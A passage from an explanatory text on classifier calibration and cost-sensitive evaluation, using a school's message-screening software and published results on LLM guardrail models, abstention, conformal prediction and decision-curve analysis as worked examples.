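Here the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5 points. The classifier is overconfident, with an average confidence of 88.5% and an accuracy of 80%.

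A classifier can rank messages well and still have a high ECE. If a vendor replaced every threat score with its square, 0.9 would become 0.81 and 0.5 would become 0.25. The order of the messages and the ROC AUC would stay the same, but the old and new scores can't both be correct probabilities. Conversely, if 10% of messages are threats, a program that gives every message a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate threats from other messages.

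ECE can also hide the errors that matter most. If only ten messages in 1,000 mention violence, a gap of 50 points on those ten adds just half a point to the ECE.

### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is a common way to make a classifier less overconfident. The Monday message had a raw number z of 1.6, which the logistic function turned into a score of 0.83. Temperature scaling first divides z by a number T, the temperature:

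score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 2, the score drops to 0.69. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away. Developers choose the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable on labelled examples kept out of training.

Scaling never changes the order of the scores or moves a score across 0.5, so the error rate at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. At other thresholds, it can change the decision. If the school's software locks accounts at 0.7, the Monday message triggers a lock before scaling but not afterwards. A vendor that rescales the scores should therefore reconsider the threshold too.

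The temperature corrects the classifier's overconfidence on the old data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether the correction still works under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under slight distortion, but the ECE rose significantly as the distortion increased. Averaging the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points worked better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

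A temperature fitted to the vendor's data can fail at the school. Suppose 88% of the vendor's messages with z = 4 were real threats. T = 2 gives them the right score, 0.88. If only 70% of such messages are threats at the school, the right temperature is nearly 5, but the vendor can't know this without labels from the school. If violent wording has become a running joke there and only 3% of these messages are threats, no temperature works, because scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it.

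### How well calibrated are guardrail models?

Many guardrail models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Researchers can read off the probability the model gives each word and rescale the two to add up to 1. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this for nine guardrails and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for chatbots' responses. The researchers note that an ECE above 10% usually counts as poor.

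A guardrail's calibration also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard, which had the lowest average ECE for prompts, had an ECE of 5.0% on XSTest, the test suite for over-blocking, but 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. An operator who had checked only XSTest would have trusted WildGuard's confidence far too much on the OpenAI dataset.

Liu and colleagues then fitted a temperature for each guardrail on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. For responses, this lowered average ECE by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guardrails, but raised it from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, the best calibrated of the nine.

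They also tried a correction that needs no labeled data. They gave each guardrail a single space as input, which contains no evidence either way, and used the output to estimate the guardrail's bias. Llama Guard 2 classified the space as "safe" with 99% confidence. Correcting for these biases slightly improved calibration on prompts for five of six guardrails, but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

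Newer guardrails still have the problem, though a different design may reduce it. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, present LLaDA-Guard, which doesn't predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" directly. It hides some words of a prompt and measures how well it can fill them in on the assumption that the prompt is safe, then does the same on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score is the difference:

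s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

The logistic function turns s into a probability. The researchers argue that this makes the score depend on the whole text rather than one alarming phrase.

The next table shows some of their results. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guardrail ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. The last column covers harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

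| Guardrail | AUPRC | F-score | Average ECE | ECE on harmless prompts with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 94.1 | 82.8 | 13.8% | 23.5% |
| WildGuard | 92.7 | 84.8 | 10.9% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 84.9 | 8.8% | 15.1% |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best of these four but had the worst average calibration. LLaDA-Guard had the best average calibration. It led Llama Guard 3 by less than a point, but it also classified texts well, which Llama Guard 3 did not. LLaDA-Guard's developers made the comparison and ran Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode, which treats "controversial" texts as unsafe. This probably worsened Qwen3Guard's calibration on harmless prompts.

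LLaDA-Guard's probabilities also depend on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. When the evidence is evenly balanced, s is 0 and the stated probability is 50%. At a school where one message in 1,000 is a threat, the right probability for a message with evenly balanced evidence would be 0.1%. The school could correct for this if it knew what share of its messages were threats.

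Calibration gets much worse when the format of the input changes. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *UNIGUARD* that every public guardrail they tested had an ECE above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format, such as a log of an AI agent's actions. They rewrote 1,000 cases as prompts, responses, conversations and agent logs, and trained a small guardrail to treat all versions of a case alike. In training, they penalised it when its confidence in one version exceeded the average probability it gave the correct label in the others. This lowered its ECE on three new benchmarks by 35 points on average. The result is encouraging, but the formats were only partly new because the training data included agent logs.

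### When the model underneath changes

Some safety classifiers are small programs that run on top of a language model. The language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers, and the classifier computes its score from that list. If the operator updates the language model but keeps the old classifier, the classifier can receive a different embedding for the same text.

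In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes by altering the embeddings, for example by adding random noise. They used 10,000 comments from the Civil Comments collection, half of them toxic, and trained simple classifiers on embeddings from two small Qwen models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

Before the change, the classifiers had a ROC AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. After it, they did no better than chance, but average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6%, and answers given at 90% confidence were right 56% of the time. A figure in the same paper instead shows ECE rising from 6.1% to 26.9% and an accuracy of 36%, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Either way, an operator who monitored only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

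Confidence stayed high because noise can push z in either direction without bringing it closer to zero. If noise changes z from 1.6 to −2.1, the answer switches from 83% confidence in "toxic" to 89% confidence in "harmless".

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary updates have this effect, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. The noise also wasn't small. By the paper's formula, performance had collapsed by the time the noise added to each number in the embedding was nearly as large as a typical number in it. But the researchers' advice to retrain and retest the classifier after every update is sensible, because the operator can't tell from the classifier's confidence whether it still works.

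### Leaving uncertain cases to someone else

With abstention, the classifier decides only when its confidence is high enough and passes the other cases to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and risk is its error rate on those cases. For the 1,000 messages in the first table:

| Rule | Coverage | Mistakes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every message | 100% | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
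| Abstain below 70% confidence | 90% | 150 of 900 | 17% |
| Abstain below 90% confidence | 70% | 70 of 700 | 10% |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible cut-off. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat at 20%. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so abstention can work even when the classifier is badly calibrated. But the school can't work out the risk from the stated confidence. In the last row, the average confidence is 95%, which implies a risk of 5%, but the true risk is 10%.

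Abstention also can't remove the 70 mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. If these mostly affect one group of people, that group benefits least. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets, which they divided into groups by the correct label and by a feature that models tend to use as a shortcut. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little or lost:

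- On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The gap between the two widened from 12 to 20 points.
- On CelebA, where a model judges hair colour from photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell.
- On CivilComments, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the model abstained more.
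- On a set of chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst group first rose and then fell. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these may be the ones whom nobody has diagnosed yet.

Abstaining when confidence is low can reduce a classifier's accuracy. Each answer can be plotted on a line, to the right of zero if it is correct and to the left if it is wrong, with its distance from zero showing the classifier's confidence. Abstention removes the answers closest to zero. If one group's answers form a bell curve centred half a standard deviation to the right of zero, 69% of them are correct, and removing everything within one standard deviation of zero raises accuracy to 82%. If another group's curve is centred half a standard deviation to the left,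 31% of its answers are correct, and the same cut lowers accuracy to 18%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention raises accuracy on groups where the classifier is right more than half the time and lowers it on groups where the classifier is right less than half the time.

Training with group DRO, which focuses on the worst-performing group, largely solved the problem. The groups had similar accuracy before abstention, and abstention then helped all of them. But group DRO requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. If the school's classifier confidently misreads one group's slang, and the school hasn't recorded who uses that slang, staff will mostly check other pupils' messages while average accuracy improves.

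### A second model that looks for mistakes

An operator can use a second model, rather than the guardrail's own confidence, to judge whether a decision is likely to be right. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) gave a second model each text along with the guardrail's decision and asked whether the decision was right. They used 13 datasets and always tested the second model on a dataset not used to prepare it. The table compares trusting every guardrail decision with using the best second model.

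| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Second model's accuracy in judging its decisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 25.8 points |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 68% | 79% | 11.2 points |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 13.6 points |

The second model helped most with the weakest guardrail, Granite Guardian. This is partly because a weaker guardrail leaves more mistakes to find, but the second model also cut a larger share of Granite Guardian's errors. Compared with trusting every decision, it cut errors by 62% for Granite Guardian, 35% for Qwen3Guard and 44% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Three guardrails are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard had a larger reduction than Qwen3Guard despite being the stronger of the two.

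The best second model in each case was GPT-5.4, a large language model from OpenAI, with ten labelled examples in its prompt. When there are only two labels, judging a decision wrong is the same as choosing the other label, so GPT-5.4 was acting as a second classifier. The table shows that it was more accurate than the guardrails on these datasets. Cheaper models helped less. A small network that worked from embeddings improved Granite Guardian by 14.4 points but GPT-OSS-Safeguard by only 1.2.

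Faulkner and colleagues couldn't get probabilities from GPT-5.4, so they tested abstention with the cheaper models. These were poorly calibrated on unseen datasets, with an expected calibration error of about 21% at best, but their probabilities still helped rank decisions by how likely they were to be wrong. Without abstention, the guardrails were wrong on about 33% to 44% of the pooled test examples. To reduce the error rate to 10%, the best cheap models had to abstain on 64% to 76% of decisions, depending on the guardrail.

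An operator might do worse than this, because finding the cut-off for a 10% error rate requires labels from the new data. The figures also may not apply to ordinary conversations, because many of the datasets consist of attacks on chatbots.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee instead of an estimate. The classifier may answer with a set of labels, such as "threat or harmless", and the set contains the right label at least as often as the user demands, say 95% of the time. This works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. In a simple version:

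1. The vendor takes 99 labelled messages that it didn't use in training. For each, it calculates a mismatch, which is 1 minus the score that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. It sorts the 99 mismatches and takes the 95th smallest as a cut-off, say 0.75.
3. For a new message, the classifier's answer includes every label whose mismatch is no higher than 0.75.

The Monday message has a threat score of 0.83. The mismatch is 0.17 for "threat" and 0.83 for "harmless", so the answer is "threat" alone. For a message with a threat score of 0.60, the mismatches are 0.40 and 0.60, so the answer includes both labels and the school would pass the message to staff.

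The guarantee depends on the new message being exchangeable with the 99 old ones, which means that all 100 were equally likely to arrive in any order. The mismatch for the new message's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and if it is, the answer includes the correct label.

This guarantee holds only on average across all messages. If threats are rare enough, a classifier that always answers "harmless" meets it and still misses every threat. The school would need a separate guarantee for threats, and enough labelled threats to calculate it.

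The promise can also fail under distribution shift, because the old and new messages are no longer exchangeable. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed this with measurements of aircraft wing noise. The method predicted a range for each noise level, and 90% of the ranges were meant to contain the true value. When the test data resembled the old data, 90.2% did, but the figure fell to 82.2% when the researchers made some kinds of measurement more common in the test data.

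Their correction gives each old example a weight equal to its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old. If slang appears in 10% of the vendor's messages and 40% of the school's, each old message with slang gets a weight of 4 and every other message a weight of 0.67. The vendor then chooses the cut-off from the weighted mismatches. In the noise experiment, this brought the figure back to 90.8%. The researchers knew the exact weights there, but Tibshirani and colleagues say a user could also estimate them from many unlabelled examples.

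The correction applies only to covariate shift, where the same input still has the same chance of each label. It also requires every kind of new message to appear somewhere in the old data, because only messages in that data can be reweighted. If pupils in conflict with the school start to say seriously what they used to say as a joke, the weights may not change at all, and the guarantee no longer holds.

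### Sarcasm and missing context

Confidence can reveal ambiguity if the classifier has learned that similar wording is often used both sincerely and sarcastically. Its score is then close to 0.5, and it abstains. But the Edinburgh tweet looks like ordinary praise, so a classifier that uses only the words reasonably assigns high confidence to the wrong label.

Better calibration wouldn't fix this. When most of the pupils who wrote the Monday message were bantering, the correct probability that it was harmful was 3%. A classifier that gives this probability is perfectly calibrated for the message and 97% confident that it is harmless. Staff who check only decisions below 90% confidence would never see the message, although a few of the pupils who write it mean it. If the classifier instead gave it 20%, the correct probability for reported messages, its confidence would be 80% and staff would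 see every copy, including the jokes.

A guardrail can also be overconfident when it has the relevant context. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several guardrails a little at a time and recorded the probability of "unsafe" at each step. In variants of a request for someone's credit card details, including one about a fictional person, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the conventional guardrails' answers. Moving the phrase within the sentence could reverse the decision. On XSTest prompts, the probability often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as an alarming fragment appeared. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities changed more gradually.

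This tests whether a guardrail's confidence responds to context that is present, not whether it falls when context is missing. To test that more directly, researchers could take messages whose label depends on an earlier event, show a classifier each message with and without a description of the event, and check whether its confidence is lower without the description. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus would suit this test because it pairs each reply with its situation.

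The school could also choose some messages for checking by subject instead of confidence. If staff read every message about burning the building down, whatever its score, they would see the classifier's confident mistakes as well as its uncertain ones. This takes more staff time and works only for subjects the school has thought of in advance.

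## What does an error rate mean once mistakes have a price?

When staff at the school decide which messages to check, they weigh their time against the harm of missing a real threat. An error rate doesn't help them do this, because it counts a false alarm and a miss equally. To compare the two, the school has to give each a misclassification cost, which can measure money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

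### When acting is worth it

Let p be the probability that a message is a threat, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the school acts on the message, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the message pass, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends the option with the lower expected cost. The school should therefore act when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

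p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. The school should then act on a message even if it is 98% likely to be harmless.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad one mistake is assumed to be relative to the other. The school's software locked accounts at a score of 0.7. If the scores are correct probabilities, this makes sense only if a false alarm is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 times, as bad as a missed threat. Few schools would agree with that. The common default of 0.5 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad.

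Each cost is the cost of a mistake minus the cost of the correct decision. Dealing with a caught threat also takes staff time, so C_FN is the cost of missing a threat minus the cost of catching it. Elkan uses a dataset of German loan applicants to show how easily people get this wrong. Its published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for rejecting someone who would have repaid, and 0 for both correct decisions. But the bank has the same amount of money after rejecting either kind of applicant, so the two rejections can't have different costs. The 1 is profit the bank failed to make, measured from a different starting point from the other costs.

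This doesn't change the decision about any one applicant, because the bank should reject at a one-in-six chance of default under either way of counting. But it distorts totals for groups with different shares of good applicants. Anyone who compares a classifier's total cost before and after a change in the base rate could make the same mistake.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of it if it approves a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

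### The same classifier on two sets of messages

Suppose the vendor sells an improved classifier that catches 95% of real threats. It flags 20% of violent jokes and 0.8% of other harmless messages. Violent jokes make up 0.1% of harmless messages in the vendor's test set, but they could make up as much as 5% at the school. The table shows the classifier's results on a million messages, of which 100 are real threats. A false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 99.

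| | Jokes are 0.1% of harmless messages | Jokes are 5% of harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms from violent jokes | 200 | 10,000 |
| False alarms from other messages | 7,990 | 7,600 |
| All false alarms | 8,190 | 17,600 |
| Precision | 1.15% | 0.54% |
| Cost of acting on every flag | 8,690 | 18,090 |
| Cost of flagging nothing | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Gain from acting on flags | 1,210 | −8,190 |

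The total harm from acting on flags is the number of false alarms plus 5 × 99 for the five missed threats. The classifier is worth using until jokes exceed about 0.7% of harmless messages. Beyond that, the school would do better to switch it off, even though its accuracy on each kind of message hasn't changed.

As with the chess comments, real cases are so rare that most flags are false alarms even in the better case. Precision is the average probability that a flagged message is a threat, so acting on every flag is better than doing nothing whenever precision is above the threshold. That holds here, because the precision of 1.15% is above the 1% threshold.

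Choosing by error rate would be a mistake here, because in both cases it favors a program that never flags anything. That program is wrong about only 0.01% of messages, while the classifier is wrong about 0.82% in the first case and 1.76% in the second.

The school could reduce the loss in the second case by acting only on the highest scores, which are more likely to belong to real threats. But it would first have to find out that the jokes had become more common.

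### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, there is an exact correction. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use it to adapt medical models to places where a disease is more or less common. It works with odds, which are p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

The Monday message scored 0.83, or odds of about 4.9 to 1. Suppose this score is correct for data in which one message in ten is a threat, as in the vendor's original test. The base-rate odds are 1 to 9 in that data but 1 to 9,999 at the school, where one message in 10,000 is a threat. The school's odds are 1,111 times lower, which reduces the message's odds to about 0.0044 to 1, a probability of 0.44%. The message looked very likely to be a threat, but it is now below the 1% threshold. Only messages with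 an original score above about 0.92 would reach it.

Elkan proves the same result, which lets a classifier give correct probabilities for a population it wasn't trained on, provided the mix of cases within each class stays the same. Flores and colleagues consider that realistic in many clinical settings, since a disease tends to cause the same symptoms wherever it occurs. It isn't true of the million messages, because the harmless ones in the table's second column include 50 times as many violent jokes as those in the first. The correction changes nothing here, since one message in 10,000 is a threat in both columns.

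Developers can also build the costs into the training data. Elkan shows that if a method normally decides at a probability of 50%, giving each harmless example 1/99 of its usual weight lowers the threshold to 1%. But he argues that reweighting has little effect on the standard methods of the time, and recommends training on the original data and then applying the threshold to the classifier's probabilities. This requires well-calibrated probabilities.

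### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the threshold rule into a way to compare medical prediction models. They assume that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment shows how the patient weighs the two mistakes. For a threshold t and N cases in total:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

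Net benefit is measured in true positives, which here are caught threats. At a threshold of 1%, each false alarm subtracts 1/99 of a caught threat. When few messages are jokes, the school's classifier catches 95 threats and raises 8,190 false alarms per million messages, so its net benefit is 95 − 8,190/99, or about 12. That is as good as catching 12 threats with no false alarms.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. The next table gives the school's net benefit at four thresholds, in threats per million messages. The flags are the same at all four, and only the weight given to a miss changes.

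| Threshold | A miss is as bad as | Jokes are 0.1% | Jokes are 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 false alarms | −72 | −264 |
| 1% | 99 false alarms | 12 | −83 |
| 0.5% | 199 false alarms | 54 | 7 |
| 0.2% | 499 false alarms | 79 | 60 |

Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everything is far worse than the results in either column. People who disagree about how bad a miss is can still agree on what to do. If one teacher thinks a miss is as bad as 199 false alarms and another thinks it is as bad as 499, both should want the classifier, however common the jokes are.

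*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains the method with an invented study of men who may need a prostate biopsy. One man in ten has an aggressive cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats missing a cancer as nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. At that threshold, a test that finds 40% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men has a net benefit of 3 cancers per 100 men (4 cancers found, minus one-ninth of the 9 unnecessary biopsies), while a biopsy for everyone has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 5%, the test has a net benefit of 3.5 and a biopsy for everyone has 5.3, so a patient who is very worried about cancer should have a biopsy without taking the test first.

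Net benefit also depends on calibration, which ROC AUC doesn't measure. If a model's predictions were all divided by ten, a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. Developers often face a milder version of this problem. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* mentions two real prostate cancer models. The one with the higher ROC AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. Those facts alone don't settle which model a doctor should use.

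Using a classifier can do harm even when it makes no mistakes. To account for this harm, Vickers and colleagues ask how many people one would test, at most, with a perfect model to find one true case. They then subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. For the school, the harm might be the loss of privacy when software scans every pupil's messages. If the school would scan at most 100,000 messages with a perfect classifier to find one threat, it should subtract 10 threats per million messages. The classifier's net benefit would then fall from 12 per million to 2.

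### When the classifier can pass a case to a person

Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, propose a measure for classifiers that can abstain. A correct decision is worth 1, a mistake −k, and an abstention 0. If the classifier abstains on a share ρ of cases and is right about a share α of the others, then:

value = (1 − ρ) × (α − k × (1 − α))

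A value of zero means that using the classifier is no better than having none. If its probabilities are correct, it should answer only when its confidence is above k / (k + 1), which is 80% for k = 4 and 91% for k = 10.

Sayin and colleagues applied this rule to existing text classifiers. The table shows some of their results for detecting hate speech in tweets and judging whether reviews of kitchen products are favourable.

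| Task and model | Accuracy | F-score | Value, k = 1 | Value, k = 4 | Value, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, decision trees | 82.2% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Hate speech, recurrent network | 73.2% | 0.62 | 0.46 | −0.21 | −1.50 |
| Reviews, SieBERT | 86.5% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Reviews, fine-tuned GPT-3 | 85.3% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Reviews, logistic regression | 78.2% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
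| Reviews, T5 | 77.7% | 0.77 | 0.56 | −0.11 | −1.45 |

The two hate speech models had almost the same F-score, but when a mistake was four times as bad as a correct answer was good, one was useful and the other was worse than having no classifier. SieBERT was the most accurate model on reviews, but at k = 10 it was worse than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old method.

T5 scored −1.45 at k = 10, the same value it would have had if it had never abstained (0.777 − 10 × 0.223). It must have been more than 91% confident in nearly every answer, although 22% of its answers were wrong. When Sayin and colleagues corrected the confidence of some of the models with temperature scaling, nearly all of those models' negative values disappeared. The recurrent network's value at k = 4, for example, rose from −0.21 to zero. So the negative values come mainly from overconfidence, which an operator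 can often reduce. All of these models are old, and the table is weak evidence of how current ones would do.

The measure treats referring a case to a person as the default, with no penalty, but a school can't have staff read a million messages. Suppose that reading one message counts as 0.05 units of harm, a twentieth as much as a false alarm, and that staff always judge correctly. The software should then let a message through if the probability of a threat is below about 0.05%, act without asking staff if it is above 95%, and otherwise ask them.

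If staff read every flagged message before anyone acts, the total cost in the worked example falls to about 910 units with few jokes and 1,380 with many, compared with 9,900 for flagging nothing. The increase in jokes that made automatic action harmful now adds only about 470 units. Real staff would do worse, because they can't always tell what a pupil meant, and reading between 86 and 185 harmless messages for every real threat could make them careless.

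### Accuracy with weights

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, put the costs into ordinary accuracy. Their weighted accuracy (WA) gives real cases a weight w and harmless ones a weight 1 − w:

WA = (w × true positives + (1 − w) × true negatives) / (w × all real cases + (1 − w) × all harmless cases)

where w = C_FN / (C_FN + C_FP). In their example, 20 of 100 cases are real and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A program that never flags anything has an accuracy of 80%, and a classifier that catches 15 real cases with 30 false alarms has only 65%. Weighted accuracy reverses the order, with 31% for the program and 71% for the classifier.

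If every miss has one fixed cost and every false alarm has another, the classifier with the highest weighted accuracy also has the lowest total cost. Subtracting weighted accuracy from 1 gives the classifier's cost as a share of the worst possible cost. This is the same calculation as normalized excess cost, but with weights based on harm instead of annotators' votes.

Weighted accuracy and net benefit rank the school's options in the same order. Weighted accuracy is 99.1% for the classifier when there are few jokes, 99.0% for flagging nothing, and 98.2% for the classifier when there are many jokes. In the last case the school should switch the classifier off, but that is hard to tell from 98.2% alone. Net benefit shows it directly, because it is negative whenever the classifier does worse than flagging nothing.

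Developers often test on equal numbers of real and harmless cases so that rare cases count for more. Lombardo and colleagues also show that accuracy on such a test ranks classifiers by the total harm from their mistakes only if the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm equals the ratio of harmless cases to real ones. For the school, a miss would have to be 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad could choose the wrong classifier from a balanced test.

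Ranking classifiers by ordinary accuracy also implies a judgment about how bad mistakes are. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Sayin and colleagues say that it sets the penalty for mistakes to zero. A model gets no credit for declining to answer, so a wrong answer counts as no worse than none. The two accounts are compatible because Flores and colleagues compare the two kinds of mistake with each other, while Sayin and colleagues compare a mistake with an abstention.

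Neither weighting of errors is realistic for most serious decisions, but accuracy remains one of the measures researchers report most often. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and ROC AUC was the most common at the third, a health conference. For a well-calibrated classifier, ROC AUC averages performance over many thresholds, weighted by how often the classifier gives each score, so the classifier's own scores determine how much a miss counts, regardless of how serious patients or pupils would consider it.

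When it is unclear how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the loss from errors over a range of thresholds. The Brier score, an old measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the label (1 or 0), and it equals the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. But the half of that range above 50% is appropriate only if a false alarm is worse than a miss. Flores and colleagues therefore limit the average to thresholds that someone could reasonably defend, which for the school might run from 0.2% to 2%.

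### Why rare misses are hard to rule out

All these calculations assume the 95% recall is correct. Recall is hard to measure when real threats are rare, and proving that the classifier almost never misses one is even harder.

Suppose a classifier catches all 300 real threats in a test. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − m)^300, which is 5% when m is about 1%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. More generally, after n threats without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n.

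| Miss rate to rule out | Real threats needed, with no misses | Random messages needed at one threat in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 590,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |

At ten seconds per message, labeling three million messages would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work. A single miss among the 300 threats would also raise the limit to about 1.6%.

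Staff could find real threats much faster by reading only flagged messages, but they would find only the threats that the classifier caught. In the worked example, about one in every 200,000 unflagged messages is a missed threat. Staff could look for these by reading the unflagged messages with fairly high scores. This saves a lot of reading if most missed threats have such scores, but it finds none of the threats that the classifier confidently labelled harmless.

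The school could also collect threats from past incidents or write its own. It could manage 300 of these, and a classifier that failed on them would be a bad choice. But the 1% limit applies only to threats like the ones in the test. Threats from past incidents are ones that somebody noticed, so they may be more obvious than those nobody noticed.

Even precision is hard to measure here. If staff checked 1,000 flagged messages, they could expect to find 11 or 12 real threats when jokes are rare and about five when jokes are common, but chance variation could hide the difference. They would have to check roughly 20,000 flags to distinguish a precision of 1.15% from the break-even point of 1%, and that is more than twice as many flags as the classifier produces from a million messages.

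Vickers and colleagues argue that such uncertainty matters little when somebody has to choose now. A commuter with data on two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference could be due to chance. They accept that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed. A school can often do that research before it decides, by running a classifier without acting on the flags while it collects more labels.

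### Costs that people dispute or cannot price

The figure of 99 in the worked example is invented, and a real school would struggle to agree on one. Medicine has the same problem. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says the ratio of the two harms is typically subjective and varies between doctors and between patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* goes further, saying that in most applications the harms are unknown and impossible to measure.

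The usual approach is to test a range of thresholds, as *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends. In the prostate example, Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% because they think no reasonable patient or doctor would demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tests thresholds from 5% to 20%. It gives the lower limit because bleeding after a tonsillectomy usually occurs in 0.8% to 3.5% of patients, and the upper limit because doing nothing at a higher risk would be unreasonable. The lower limit is questionable, because a threshold should depend on how harmful the treatment is compared with the bleeding, not on how common bleeding is. Merely watching a patient more closely might be worthwhile at a risk of 3%.

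People who can't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm may still be able to choose between outcomes. Lombardo and colleagues suggest asking them to rank a few simple classifiers, such as one that flags everything and one that misses most real cases, and working out which ratios fit the ranking. In their example, the answers imply that a miss is between 11.4 and 12.7 times as bad as a false alarm. That range is misleadingly precise because it depends on how many mistakes the imaginary classifiers make. If they get half of the cases in a class wrong instead of 60%, the same ranking fits any ratio from 9.5 to 19.

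The school could use its two cases in this way. If staff would accept 8,190 false alarms to catch 95 threats, they think a miss is at least 86 times as bad as a false alarm. If they would refuse 17,600, they think it is at most 185 times as bad. For auditors judging whether a company will go bankrupt, Lombardo and colleagues cite earlier studies that put the ratio at 10 to 50.

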